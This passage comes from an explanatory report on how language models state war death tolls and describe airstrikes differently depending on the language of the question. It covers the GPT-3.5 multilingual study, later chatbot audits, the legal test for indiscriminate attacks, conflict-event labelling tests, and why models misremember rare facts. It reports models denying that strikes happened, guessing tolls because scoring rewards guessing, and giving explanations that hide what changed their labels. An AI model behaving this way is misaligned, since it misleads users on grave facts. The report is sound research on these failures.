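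If the average covered all 50 Israeli strikes, a standard error of 11 points would mean that the gap had a standard deviation of about 78 points across strikes (11 × √50). If the gaps were also normally distributed, the Hebrew figure would be the higher of the two for about a third of the strikes. A user who got a toll in Hebrew therefore couldn't correct it by adding a fixed percentage.

### Answers that denied the strike

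Some replies gave no toll for the strike because they denied that it had happened or described a different event. When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked in Turkish how many people Turkish airstrikes had killed, GPT-3.5 often mentioned 13 Turkish soldiers who died in a cave. This seems to refer to 13 Turkish citizens who were abducted and killed in 2021 by the PKK, the Kurdish armed group fighting Turkey.

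Evasive answers were far more common in the attacker's language, but it is hard to say how common because neither version of the study states what its counts measure. They can't be numbers of strikes, because the article reports 52 for Turkish and covers only 50 strikes. The text refers to "responses", which makes sense for the preprint. The preprint has 100 responses per language, so 29% of the Hebrew ones would have been evasive. The article has 2,500 per language, so a count of 50 would be only 2%. A fall from 29% to 2% would be strange for the same model and almost the same procedure.

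Both versions also say that the gap would rise above 50% if evasive answers counted as zero deaths. This claim fits the preprint's numbers but not the article's, at least if the evasive answers were spread evenly over the strikes and the other replies all gave a number:

- In the preprint, a 26% gap could mean averages of 20 deaths in Arabic and 15.4 in Hebrew. If 5% of the Arabic answers and 29% of the Hebrew ones become zeros, the averages fall to 19 and 10.9, and the gap rises to 54%.
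- In the article, a 34% gap could mean averages of 20 and 14.2. If 2% of the Hebrew answers become zeros, their average falls to 13.9, and the gap rises only to 36%.

The article's counts may be percentages, or the sentence about 50% may be left over from the preprint. The direction of the difference is clear either way. Steinert and Kazenwadel have put data and their query script in a public repository, so recounting the replies could settle the question.

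Counting these answers as zero is also debatable. A user who reads that a strike never happened may well conclude that nobody died, but one who reads about the 13 people in the cave gets a number for the wrong event. The article also sometimes describes evasive answers as ones in which GPT-3.5 said it didn't know of the strike, which can be honest and is much less misleading than denying that the strike happened.

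### Comparing the answers with news reports and UCDP

A gap between the death tolls a model gives in two languages doesn't show which figure is right. The Hebrew answers could be too low, the Arabic answers could be too high, or both could be wrong in the same direction.

To check, Steinert and Kazenwadel searched LexisNexis, a news archive, for Arabic reports on the 50 Israeli strikes. They looked for the Arabic word for "airstrike" with the place name in reports from the day of each strike and the next three days. They machine-translated the results, read them, and matched each report to a strike using details such as the time of day or who the victims were. They left out tolls that covered several attacks.

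For the strikes found in the Arabic news, GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were on average significantly higher than the reported tolls, which matched UCDP's best estimates. According to the article, GPT-3.5's figures were too high "in both languages", although its chart shows only the Arabic ones. So the Hebrew answers were probably closer to the reference counts, though they were still too high.

This partly conflicts with one of the article's conclusions, that people in the attacking country "may underestimate the human toll" because of such answers. The numbers given to Israelis who asked in Hebrew would have been too high on average, so the risk of underestimating came mainly from the evasive answers.

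UCDP and the Arabic news may have relied on the same agency reports, so their matching figures may not be independent. Still, the match makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5's high answers came from exaggerated tolls in the Arabic press. Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect instead that the model mixed up different attacks.

The comparison also covers only averages, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 gave exactly the right toll or how far off a typical answer was. A few answers in the hundreds could raise the average a lot even if most of the others were close.

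Only one of the 50 Turkish strikes had a Turkish news report that gave a death count. That report gave one death in Sinjar, Iraq, on 15 August 2018, where UCDP recorded five. LexisNexis doesn't cover Hebrew or Kurdish news. The researchers could still have compared GPT-3.5's answers about the Turkish strikes with UCDP's best estimates, but the article reports no such comparison, so it doesn't show whether the Kurdish figures were too high, the Turkish ones too low, or both.

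### GPT-4, and how far the result reaches

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated a smaller version of the test on GPT-4, with ten strikes per conflict. The average tolls were again higher in Arabic and Kurdish, and evasive answers were again more common in Hebrew and Turkish. GPT-4 gave fewer evasive answers than GPT-3.5, but also fewer exact tolls. The researchers think OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold facts when its training data contains little about them, which they call the model's "laziness". For death tolls, though, fewer guesses may be an improvement.

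The article calls the GPT-4 result tentative, which seems right. It describes the direction of the result but not the size, and ten strikes with few exact answers could not give a precise estimate anyway.

The main experiment's design limits how far its results apply to other wars. Steinert and Kazenwadel acknowledge that they may have picked the conflicts where a language gap was most likely, because language divides the two sides so clearly. Their results also cover only airstrikes. They tried asking about arrests, but GPT-3.5 gave too few numbers to analyse.

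All the strikes came from UCDP data, so the international media had already covered them. GPT-3.5 would probably have done worse on a strike that only a local radio station reported. The model also had no web search.

Some of the questions may not have had a single right answer, because they gave a date and a place, as UCDP does, but no target. For example, more than one strike could have hit the Nuseirat camp on 21 August 2014, during that summer's war in Gaza.

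Steinert and Kazenwadel excluded wars that involved English-speaking countries, because models perform much better in English, and they did not ask their questions in English. Asking in English too would have shown whether both local languages produced high tolls or whether GPT-3.5 gave high tolls for these strikes in any language. GPT-3.5 also translated the questions, and native speakers checked only a sample of the translations, so a mistranslated place name could have changed the answer.

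### Later tests of how language changes answers about conflicts

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have varied the language of the question in other tests, a few of which include questions about deaths, but they have not reported separately how death tolls differ between languages.

The closest is an audit of chatbots with web search. Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors?*, put 28 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine to three chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They did this once in October 2023 and again in May 2024. Two coders judged whether each answer matched a baseline that the researchers had set beforehand. These are the shares of answers that fully matched it in May 2024:

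| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (free version, GPT-3.5) | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 64% | 54% | 57% |
| Gemini | 75% | 61% | 25% |

All three did best in English. Newer versions were not always better. In 2023, Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, matched the baseline on 96% of the Ukrainian questions and 56% of the Russian ones, well above Gemini's results the next year.

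Only two of the 28 questions asked for death tolls, one for Russian soldiers and one for Ukrainian civilians. The question about Russian soldiers was among those the chatbots kept getting wrong in every language. In May 2024, Perplexity answered 27 of the 28 English questions correctly and failed to answer only this one. Copilot also failed to answer it in English. Gemini gave Russia's version without disputing it.

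The baseline for that question is uncertain. Makhortykh and colleagues accepted any answer from 120,000 Russian deaths up to August 2023, a US estimate, to 240,000, a Ukrainian one. An answer of 90,000 would have counted as wrong, even though it falls well inside the range that Radford and colleagues had estimated for six months earlier. Declining to give a number was therefore more defensible here than on most of the other questions. Makhortykh and colleagues also asked each question only once per round, so part of the difference between languages could be random variation.

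The results were similar for an older war. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026, *High-Risk Memories?*) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, again in English, Ukrainian and Russian, in September 2023. Some of the questions asked for the number of victims. In the best combination of chatbot and language, about half of the answers fully matched the historians' baseline. For Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, about 30% or fewer did. ChatGPT's accuracy varied less between languages.

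One example is the massacre of Jews at Babyn Yar, in Kyiv, in September 1941, which has an established toll of about 33,000. ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, which the coders marked as partly correct. Answers about Babyn Yar were usually accurate, but the chatbots did worse on less famous killings, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. The testers' choice of famous or obscure events can therefore raise or lower the accuracy rate they report for death tolls.

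Tests of memory still matter because current chatbots can usually search the web but don't always do so, and whether they do can depend on the language. In August 2026, Azzetta (2026, *The engine behind the answer*) ran 36 Persian and 12 English prompts about Iranian politics twice each on recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched in 21% of the Persian runs (about 15 of 72) and 54% of the English ones (13 of 24). These shares are rough because there were few runs, but the difference is large. Gemini answered most of the Persian prompts from memory even though web search was on, with no indication to the user.

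Azzetta scored how closely the answers followed the Iranian government's account, not whether any death tolls were right. Between 4% and 21% of prompts got a different score on the second run, depending on the model and search engine. This is another reason to distrust audits that ask each question once.

When chatbots do search, they may use a source in one language to answer a question in another. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day reports from BBC services, including Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The best chatbots got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to write the answer themselves.

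Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes one error in which a chatbot answered that Indians make up 10% of the world's merchant sailors. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, but the chatbot used an English-language industry site that gave the figure as 10–12%. The same thing could happen with a death toll. If a chatbot used the same outdated English report to answer a question in Hebrew and in Arabic, the two answers would agree, but both would be wrong.

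Several recent tests suggest that the direction of the language effect Steinert and Kazenwadel found in GPT-3.5 may not hold for every model. *The Shibboleth Effect* (June 2026), a study of strategic advice in English and Turkish, reports that Llama 4 gave more cooperative advice in English and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Turkish. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) varied who was asking rather than the language, and measured how consistent each model's facts were. Of all its topics, scores varied most between models on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, from 0.49 to 0.92, although some of the lowest-scoring model's answers were empty or invalid.

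Other results show an effect in the expected direction. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) found that models rated China and its leader Xi Jinping higher when asked in Chinese than in English. Chen and colleagues tested current models on satellite images and found that place names and dates caused more false reports of damage in languages with large Wikipedia editions. The language of a question can therefore change how strongly a model's memory affects its answer, though neither study included questions about how many people had died.

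A repeat of the airstrike experiment with web search could use the design of *Where's Waldo?* (2026), which tests GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and other models on general facts. It gives a model the same multilingual documents each time and changes only the language of the question. If the model received the same two reports of a strike, one in Hebrew and one in Arabic, with each version of the question, a difference between the two tolls it gave could not come from the search results.

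## Child and female victims, and whether an attack is called indiscriminate

People who ask how many died in an airstrike may also ask how many of the dead were women and children, or whether the attack was indiscriminate. "Indiscriminate" has a legal definition, and applying it requires facts that a death toll doesn't contain.

### What makes an attack indiscriminate

The main legal text is Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains the test in its database of the rules of war. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, an attack is indiscriminate if it is of a kind that strikes military targets and civilians without distinction, for any of these reasons:

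- The attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective.
- They use a weapon or method that they cannot direct at one, such as a rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a town.
- They use a weapon or method whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, such as a biological weapon that spreads beyond the soldiers it first infects.

Article 51 describes two more kinds of indiscriminate attack, which the ICRC's glossary entry *Indiscriminate attacks* also covers. One is treating separate military objectives as a single target, for example by bombing a whole district that contains two barracks. The other is an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its expected military advantage. A separate paragraph, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, prohibits deliberately attacking civilians. Firing an accurate missile at a school to kill the pupils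 breaks that rule, whether or not anyone calls the attack indiscriminate.

Israel and Turkey, whose airstrikes Steinert and Kazenwadel studied, have not joined the Protocol. But the ICRC considers the definition part of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed. It also considers the definition applicable in civil wars as well as wars between states. Many military manuals, including Israel's, contain all or part of the definition.

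Conflict researchers use "indiscriminate" more loosely. Steinert and Kazenwadel call violence selective if the attackers use force against the people they intend to hit and avoid harming others, and indiscriminate if they deliberately strike without precision. Their definition doesn't require weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

Three invented attacks show why a death count can't settle the legal question:

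1. Soldiers fire unguided rockets towards a town without aiming at anything in particular. The rockets land in a field and kill nobody.
2. A pilot destroys an arms depot. Twelve civilians were hiding inside, although the planners had checked and had no reason to expect them.
3. A guided missile kills a low-ranking fighter at a wedding, along with 12 guests whose deaths the planners expected.

The rocket attack is indiscriminate even though it killed nobody. The depot and wedding strikes each killed 12 civilians, but only the wedding strike is likely to count as indiscriminate under Article 51, because the expected harm was excessive. The wedding strike is harder to classify under the researchers' definition because the missile was precise.

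The number of dead children can still be useful evidence. If 20 pupils die in a school at midday, the attackers will struggle to argue that they expected the building to be empty. But investigators also have to find out what the attackers were aiming at and what they knew.

### What GPT-3.5 wrote about the victims

Besides asking for death tolls, Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 an open question: "What happened in the Israeli airstrike on date X in location Y?" This time they told the model to act as a helpful advisor, because they wanted a description rather than an exact number. They counted the most common words in the answers and coded by hand how often the answers mentioned civilian deaths, dead children and female victims. They also looked for references to the United Nations and human rights.

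| What the answers mentioned | Arabic compared with Hebrew | Kurdish compared with Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | More than 2 times as often | About 1.5 times as often |
| Killed children | 6 times as often | 10 times as often |
| Female victims | 3 times as often | Not given |
| International condemnation | 11 times as often | Not given |
| "Human rights" | Not given | 1.33 times as often |
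| "Terrorist" | Less than one-sixth as often | Slightly less often |

The Arabic answers mentioned the United Nations 13 times, and the Hebrew answers never did. "Hamas" was the fourth most common word in the Hebrew answers but not among the top 15 in the Arabic ones. "Kurd" was the fourth most common in Kurdish but outside the top 15 in Turkish. "Innocent" appeared only in Kurdish. The two conflicts differed most in the use of "terrorist", which was over six times as common in Hebrew as in Arabic but only 8% more common in Turkish than in Kurdish.

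These figures count mentions, not victims, so an answer that reports one dead child counts the same as an answer that reports 15. The ratios also don't show how many mentions there were. Six times as often could mean 60 mentions against 10, which would be strong evidence, or 6 against 1, which would be much weaker.

Some of the gap may come from answers that denied the strike had happened, because such answers have no victims to describe. Suppose the open question drew evasive answers at the rates in the death-toll preprint, 29% in Hebrew and 5% in Arabic, and that one in five of the remaining answers in each language mentioned dead children. Then 100 answers in each language would include 19 mentions in Arabic and about 14 in Hebrew, a ratio of about 1.3. Evasive answers could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

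It is also unclear which language gave the better descriptions, because the study didn't compare them with a list of victims. An answer could mislead by leaving out children who were killed, or falsely mention dead children when there were none. UCDP's records can't settle this because they don't give the victims' ages.

Steinert and Kazenwadel conclude from GPT-3.5's mentions of civilians, children, women and international law that it described the attacks as more indiscriminate in the language of the group under attack. They don't report how often it called a strike indiscriminate, or what it wrote about the target and the weapon. If GPT-3.5 wrote that a missile killed a commander and his two children, that would add to the count of killed children, even though it describes an attack on a specific person. A description of aircraft flattening a whole district would add nothing if it didn't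 mention the victims. The results show a large difference in emphasis, but they don't show whether GPT-3.5 applied either definition differently in the two languages.

The researchers also compared the tone of GPT-3.5's Arabic answers with that of Arabic news articles about five of the Israeli strikes. They translated both into English and used four standard methods to score how positive or negative each text was. GPT-3.5's answers were consistently more negative. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because there were only five strikes and the texts may have differed in content. A news article may include diplomatic statements and background, while a short answer about an airstrike mostly describes deaths and destruction.

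### Nobody seems to have tested the numbers of women and children

I found no test that compares a model's count of the women or children killed in an attack with a human monitor's count, so the accuracy of these figures is unknown, even for models whose overall death tolls researchers have tested.

The closest study, *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025), used a language model to process more than 14,000 articles about the first year of the Gaza war from the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English. Whenever an article gave a number of civilian victims, the model had to return the number, the victims' side, and a "yes" or "no" for whether they included a child.

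A yes-or-no label for child victims can't be turned into a count. If an article reports 34,183 deaths, "mostly women and children", the correct label is "yes", but 34,183 is not the number of children killed. Adding up all the numbers labelled "yes" would therefore greatly overstate the total. AlShebli and colleagues instead used the labels to compare how often the outlets mentioned children on each side.

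Two people who didn't know which outlet had published each article checked how well the model found stories about individual civilians, a related task. They reviewed 1,071 results from 100 articles. The model's accuracy was 89%, its precision 96% and its recall 85%. This check didn't cover the step that labelled children.

The study also found that children are much more common in news stories than among the dead:

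| Outlet | Stories about Palestinians that mention a child | Stories about Israelis that mention a child |
|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera English | 51% | 27% |
| BBC | 55% | 36% |
| CNN | 56% | 44% |
| New York Times | 49% | 40% |

Children made up about a third of the reported Palestinian deaths in the study's figures (14,000 of 42,000) and about 3% of the Israeli ones (38 of 1,400). The stories also cover kidnapping, hunger and displacement, and a story counts if it mentions a child anywhere, so the share of stories mentioning children should differ from children's share of deaths. A model that estimated children's share of deaths from how often the news mentions them would put it far too high, especially for Israelis. Whether models do this is untested.

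A proper test would need records that give each victim's age and sex, such as lists of named dead, and would have to score women and children separately. If a strike killed ten people, including four children and three women, an answer of "ten dead, including seven women and children" would be correct but wouldn't show whether the model can give the right number of children. For a whole war, the tester would also have to choose among competing denominators for the share of women and children, as the dispute over Gaza's dead shows.

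### Battle or attack on civilians

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tests a related judgment, whether an event was a fight between armed groups or an attack on civilians. ACLED records these in separate categories, "battles" and "violence against civilians", and the paper checks whether models choose the same category as ACLED's coders.

The study used 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, all from 2020 to 2024. In each country, half involved state forces such as the army or police, and half involved non-state groups such as rebels and militias. The models read ACLED's short description of each event and classified it as a battle, violence against civilians, explosions and remote violence, a protest, a riot, or a "strategic development", which includes arrests, looting and curfews.

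Four of the models were small, general-purpose and free for anyone to download: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Muki and Owolabi also trained two models of their own, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa.

The general-purpose models chose ACLED's category for 62–70% of the events in Cameroon and 65–79% in Nigeria. The two trained models did so for 94–97% in both countries, partly because they had learned from thousands of examples how ACLED classifies events. The basic prompt gave the general-purpose models the names of the categories but not ACLED's definitions.

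Muki and Owolabi call it "false illegitimation" when a model labels a battle as violence against civilians, and "false legitimation" when it does the reverse. They calculate each error's rate as a share of the events that could be mislabelled that way. In Cameroon, for example, Gemma labelled 62 of the 339 battles as violence against civilians, a false illegitimation rate of 18.3%.

| Model | Cameroon: battles labelled as violence against civilians | Cameroon: reverse error | Nigeria: battles labelled as violence against civilians | Nigeria: reverse error |
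|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62 of 339 (18.3%) | 0 of 362 | 46 of 409 (11.2%) | 0 of 273 |
| Llama | 35 (10.3%) | 0 | 25 (6.1%) | 0 |
| Mistral | 16 (4.7%) | 6 (1.7%) | 3 (0.7%) | 3 (1.1%) |
| OLMo | 14 (4.1%) | 6 (1.7%) | 5 (1.2%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| AfroConfliBERT | 2 (0.6%) | 1 (0.3%) | 4 (1.0%) | 0 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 (0.3%) | 3 (0.8%) | 1 (0.2%) | 1 (0.4%) |

Some of Gemma's mistakes were obvious. For example, it labelled a militia attack that killed 12 security personnel at a security base in Dan Sadau, Nigeria, as violence against civilians. A researcher who relied on that label would count them as civilian deaths.

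Gemma's zeros in the other columns are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because it overused the label "violence against civilians", applying it even to a 24-hour curfew in Plateau State. A program that gave every event that label would also never mistake an attack on civilians for a battle.

Other cases are debatable. Gunmen in Oron, Nigeria, killed a police orderly and abducted a judge and a driver. ACLED classifies this as a battle, but five of the six models, including both trained ones, classified it as violence against civilians.

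Giving the models worked examples had mixed results. With three examples per category, Gemma's false illegitimation rate in Cameroon fell from 18.3% to 6.5%, but Gemma also began to make the reverse error, in 2.5% of cases. With five examples, Llama's two error rates were almost equal, at about 3.5% each. But OLMo's false illegitimation rate rose from 4.1% without examples to 11.2% with five, and Mistral's from 4.7% to 10.6%.

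Muki and Owolabi go too far in treating the line between the two categories as the line between lawful and unlawful force. Fighters in a battle can fire indiscriminately, and ACLED's label doesn't mean they acted lawfully. Airstrikes and shelling, which people often call indiscriminate, mostly belong in ACLED's category for explosions and remote violence, which neither error rate covers. The test is better evidence of whether models can identify the target than of whether they can recognise an indiscriminate attack.

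### How loaded wording changes the label

Muki and Owolabi also changed the wording of some event descriptions to see whether the models' labels would change. They added phrases such as "unprovoked" or "using excessive force". They also made neutral edits, such as replacing "said" with "stated" or "Monday" with "Tuesday", to find out how often labels change for no good reason.

Adding "violating human rights" changed four of the six labels in Cameroon (66.7%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 96%). This is the paper's most striking result, but the six cases are spread across all six models, so they probably come from a single event.

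The results for Nigeria are more reliable. "Unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 labels and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon, the same phrases changed 16.7% and 14.9%, but neutral edits changed 12.2%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Condemning phrases changed fewer of the trained models' labels in Nigeria, 8% for AfroConfliBERT and 11% for AfroConfliLLAMA, compared with 34% for OLMo and 26% for Mistral.

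A changed label isn't always a mistake. "Violating human rights" suggests that the victims were civilians, and a human coder might reconsider after reading it. "Brutally" gives no information about who the victims were, yet it changed 26% of 42 labels in Cameroon, about twice the rate for neutral edits there. This matters for real reports because each side in a war describes the other's attacks with words like these.

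Asking a model to explain its labels didn't reliably reveal the problem. When the general-purpose models changed a label, their explanations mentioned the added wording in only 8–18% of cases.

### State forces and armed groups

According to the abstract of *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, training on ACLED data did not remove a bias in favour of state forces. AfroConfliBERT was 30.7 percentage points less likely to label events in Nigeria "violence against civilians" when they involved state forces than when they involved non-state groups. The gap was 31.7 points for AfroConfliLLAMA and 36.4 points for Llama without the ACLED training.

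These gaps are weak evidence of bias because the measure does not account for what happened in the events. If militias in the sample attacked civilians more often than soldiers did, a perfectly accurate model would also show a gap.

At least 25 of the 30.7 points in the gap must already be in ACLED's own labels. AfroConfliBERT agreed with ACLED on 97.2% of the Nigerian events, so it made 28 errors in 1,000. With 500 events in each group, one error can change the gap by at most 1/500, or 0.2 points, so all 28 could account for no more than 5.6 points. ACLED's coders could be biased as well, but this test can't show that, because it treats their labels as correct.

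A fairer comparison uses only the events that ACLED classed as violence against civilians and measures how often each model recognised them as such. In Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise this violence when state forces were responsible, and OLMo was 12.5 points less likely. In one of these events, a soldier fired at a crowd during local elections in Gwanki and killed a girl. Llama and Mistral both labelled it a protest.

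On this measure, the gap remaining after training was much smaller, at 6.6 points for AfroConfliLLAMA in Nigeria and 4 points for AfroConfliBERT, though the 4-point gap could be due to chance. The errors did not always favour the state. In Cameroon, OLMo was better at recognising attacks on civilians by state forces, and AfroConfliBERT was more likely to falsely report such attacks by state forces.

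None of these rates should be applied to the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than general-purpose models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The task was also easier than reading the news, because ACLED's coders had already compared the sources and written a short account of who did what. In one description from Cameroon, abridged here, the military shot a man "mistaken for separatist". A news report might instead quote an officer who calls the man a separatist and a neighbour who calls him a farmer, and leave the reader to decide.

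### Whether models follow a definition they are given

An obvious remedy is to put the definition in the prompt. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with the codebooks that researchers write for human coders. They used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1). Each model read a sentence about two parties and chose one of 15 labels, such as "assault", "coerce", "threaten" or "protest", for what the first did to the second.

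The models performed better with clearer instructions. When the prompt gave only the names of the labels, their average F1 across the 15 labels was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633.

He and colleagues then listed the same definitions in reverse order, which shouldn't affect the answer. On a subset of 312 sentences, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so a researcher who checked only the overall score would have missed the problem.

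In another test, the researchers kept the definitions but swapped their names. For example, the definition of a threat was now named "aid", so the correct label for a threat was "aid". Given a sentence in which North Korea threatened to shell a Christmas tree, one setup still answered "threaten". F1 scores in this test ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. The researchers point out that the prompts still contained some of the original names, so the instructions were partly contradictory.

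The study gives no separate results for assault or other violent acts, and none of its labels concerns indiscriminate attacks. It also didn't test larger models. But it gives a reason to doubt that including the text of Article 51 in the prompt is enough to make a small model apply it. The model may instead use the everyday meaning of "indiscriminate", which is closer to "many civilians died".

An older system did better, with an F1 of 0.824, by dividing the task into steps. It compared each sentence with statements based on the codebook, then used a decision tree to separate acts that had happened from acts that someone had only announced. A similar method for airstrikes could ask separately what the attackers aimed at, what weapon they used and how much civilian harm they expected, with "unknown" allowed for each answer. For most strikes, at least the last question probably couldn't be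 answered from the public record.

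## Why models misremember death tolls

Steinert and Kazenwadel suspected that GPT-3.5's tolls were too high because the model had attached numbers from other attacks to the strikes they asked about. They did not test this directly but inferred it from a comparison with news reports and from research on how models recall other kinds of facts, such as birthplaces and capital cities.

### Facts that rarely appear in the training text

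A language model stores facts in its parameters, which training adjusts slightly with each piece of text. A fact that appears in thousands of documents therefore affects the parameters far more than one that appears in two.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

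People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had made the model more accurate.

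None of this research used death tolls, and the counting method would be harder to apply to them because a document that contains "Nuseirat" and "three" may have nothing to do with three deaths. The closest evidence on individual events comes from Chen and colleagues, who counted how often the public training text of OLMo 2 mentions each of 43 disasters. They then tested the model with questions about each disaster, including its date, cause and scale. The model tended to score higher on disasters with more mentions, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for the smaller version and 0.59 for the larger one (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly).

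The same pattern holds within individual languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the model it studied recalled Russian facts almost perfectly once they had appeared more than 1,000 times in the training text. A model could therefore recall a strike much better in Arabic than in Hebrew if Arabic media covered it heavily and Hebrew media barely mentioned it. Steinert and Kazenwadel say this probably explains GPT-3.5's evasive answers in Hebrew and Turkish. They could not count how often each strike appeared in GPT-3.5's training text, because OpenAI has not published that text.

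Theory also predicts errors about rare facts, even if every training document is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their proof implies that a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions and doesn't cover the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

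A model can't work out the toll of one small strike from the toll of another, just as it can't work out one person's birthday from someone else's. But small tolls are much more common than large ones, whereas all 365 birthdays are about equally likely, so a model that guesses "three" for a strike's toll will sometimes be right by luck.

### The toll of a more famous strike

Poor learning of rare facts explains why a model lacks the right number, but not why its answers are too high on average. Steinert and Kazenwadel explain the high average using co-occurrence bias, a model's tendency to give a word that often appears alongside the subject instead of the correct answer.

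In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested whether GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, favors answers that often appeared with the subject in its training data. Asked to complete "Bell Labs is owned by", GPT-J answered "Google" instead of "Nokia". Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 training documents and Nokia in only 1,744. Still, when the choice was limited to plausible answers, always picking the one that appeared most often with the subject was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J was.

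In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. For the rarest facts, the share was 95%, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any word appears with a subject more often than an answer that hardly ever does. Still, the wrong answers for these facts were strongly connected to the subject rather than random. They appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, while the correct answers appeared in about 1%.

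*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar effect by training models from scratch on artificial text. The sentences came in pairs that shared most of their words, and the few words that differed determined the correct ending. One ending appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other, and the models tended to give the common ending even when the rare one was correct. Each tenfold increase in that ratio raised the error rate by about the same amount. Errors were also more frequent when the differing words made up a smaller part of the sentence. Larger models made more errors, although all the models were small by current standards.

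Questions about airstrikes have this form. Steinert and Kazenwadel's question about the strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014 has 17 words. The same question about a more famous strike on another camp and date would differ only in "21", "August", "2014" and "Nuseirat". If the more famous strike hit the same camp earlier that month, the two questions would differ only in "21".

An invented example shows how much this could distort an average. Suppose a strike killed 3 people, and the model gives the right toll in 70% of its answers and a famous strike's toll of 40 in the other 30%. Its average answer is

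0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 40 = 14.1.

The average is almost five times the real toll, even though most of the answers are exactly right. Confusing the strike with the whole war would raise the average even more. If the model gave a cumulative toll of 2,000 in only 1% of its answers and was right in the rest, the average would be about 23.

A language gap appears if the most famous strike differs between languages:

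| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Real toll | 3 | 3 |
| Toll of the most famous strike in that language | 40 | 26 |
| Share of answers that give the famous toll | 30% | 30% |
| Average answer | 14.1 | 9.9 |

On Steinert and Kazenwadel's measure, the gap is 4.2/12, or 35%, close to the 34% they found. Both averages are also too high, which fits their comparison with news reports. The gap would be the same if both languages had the same famous strike, with a toll of 40, but the model gave that toll in about 19% of its Hebrew answers instead of 30%.

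In this example, the median answer is 3 in both languages, so a tester who reported only medians would find no error and no difference between the languages. A user who asks once would still have a substantial chance of getting 40.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it for death tolls. GPT-3.5's evasive replies about the 13 people killed in a cave did not raise the Turkish figures, because Steinert and Kazenwadel left evasive answers out of the averages. If the explanation is right, the model must have named the right strike but given another strike's toll. It could instead have generated a number typical of strikes that get into the news, which would raise the average without drawing on any one famous event.

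The published answers could help distinguish these explanations. If GPT-3.5 was substituting tolls from famous events, its 50 answers about a strike should cluster around a few numbers, and the same wrong numbers should recur across different strikes. Loose guesses would be more spread out.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know a death toll may guess instead of saying so. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess because developers judge them with tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. On those nine, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

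They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so the expression is positive only when p is greater than t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above t.

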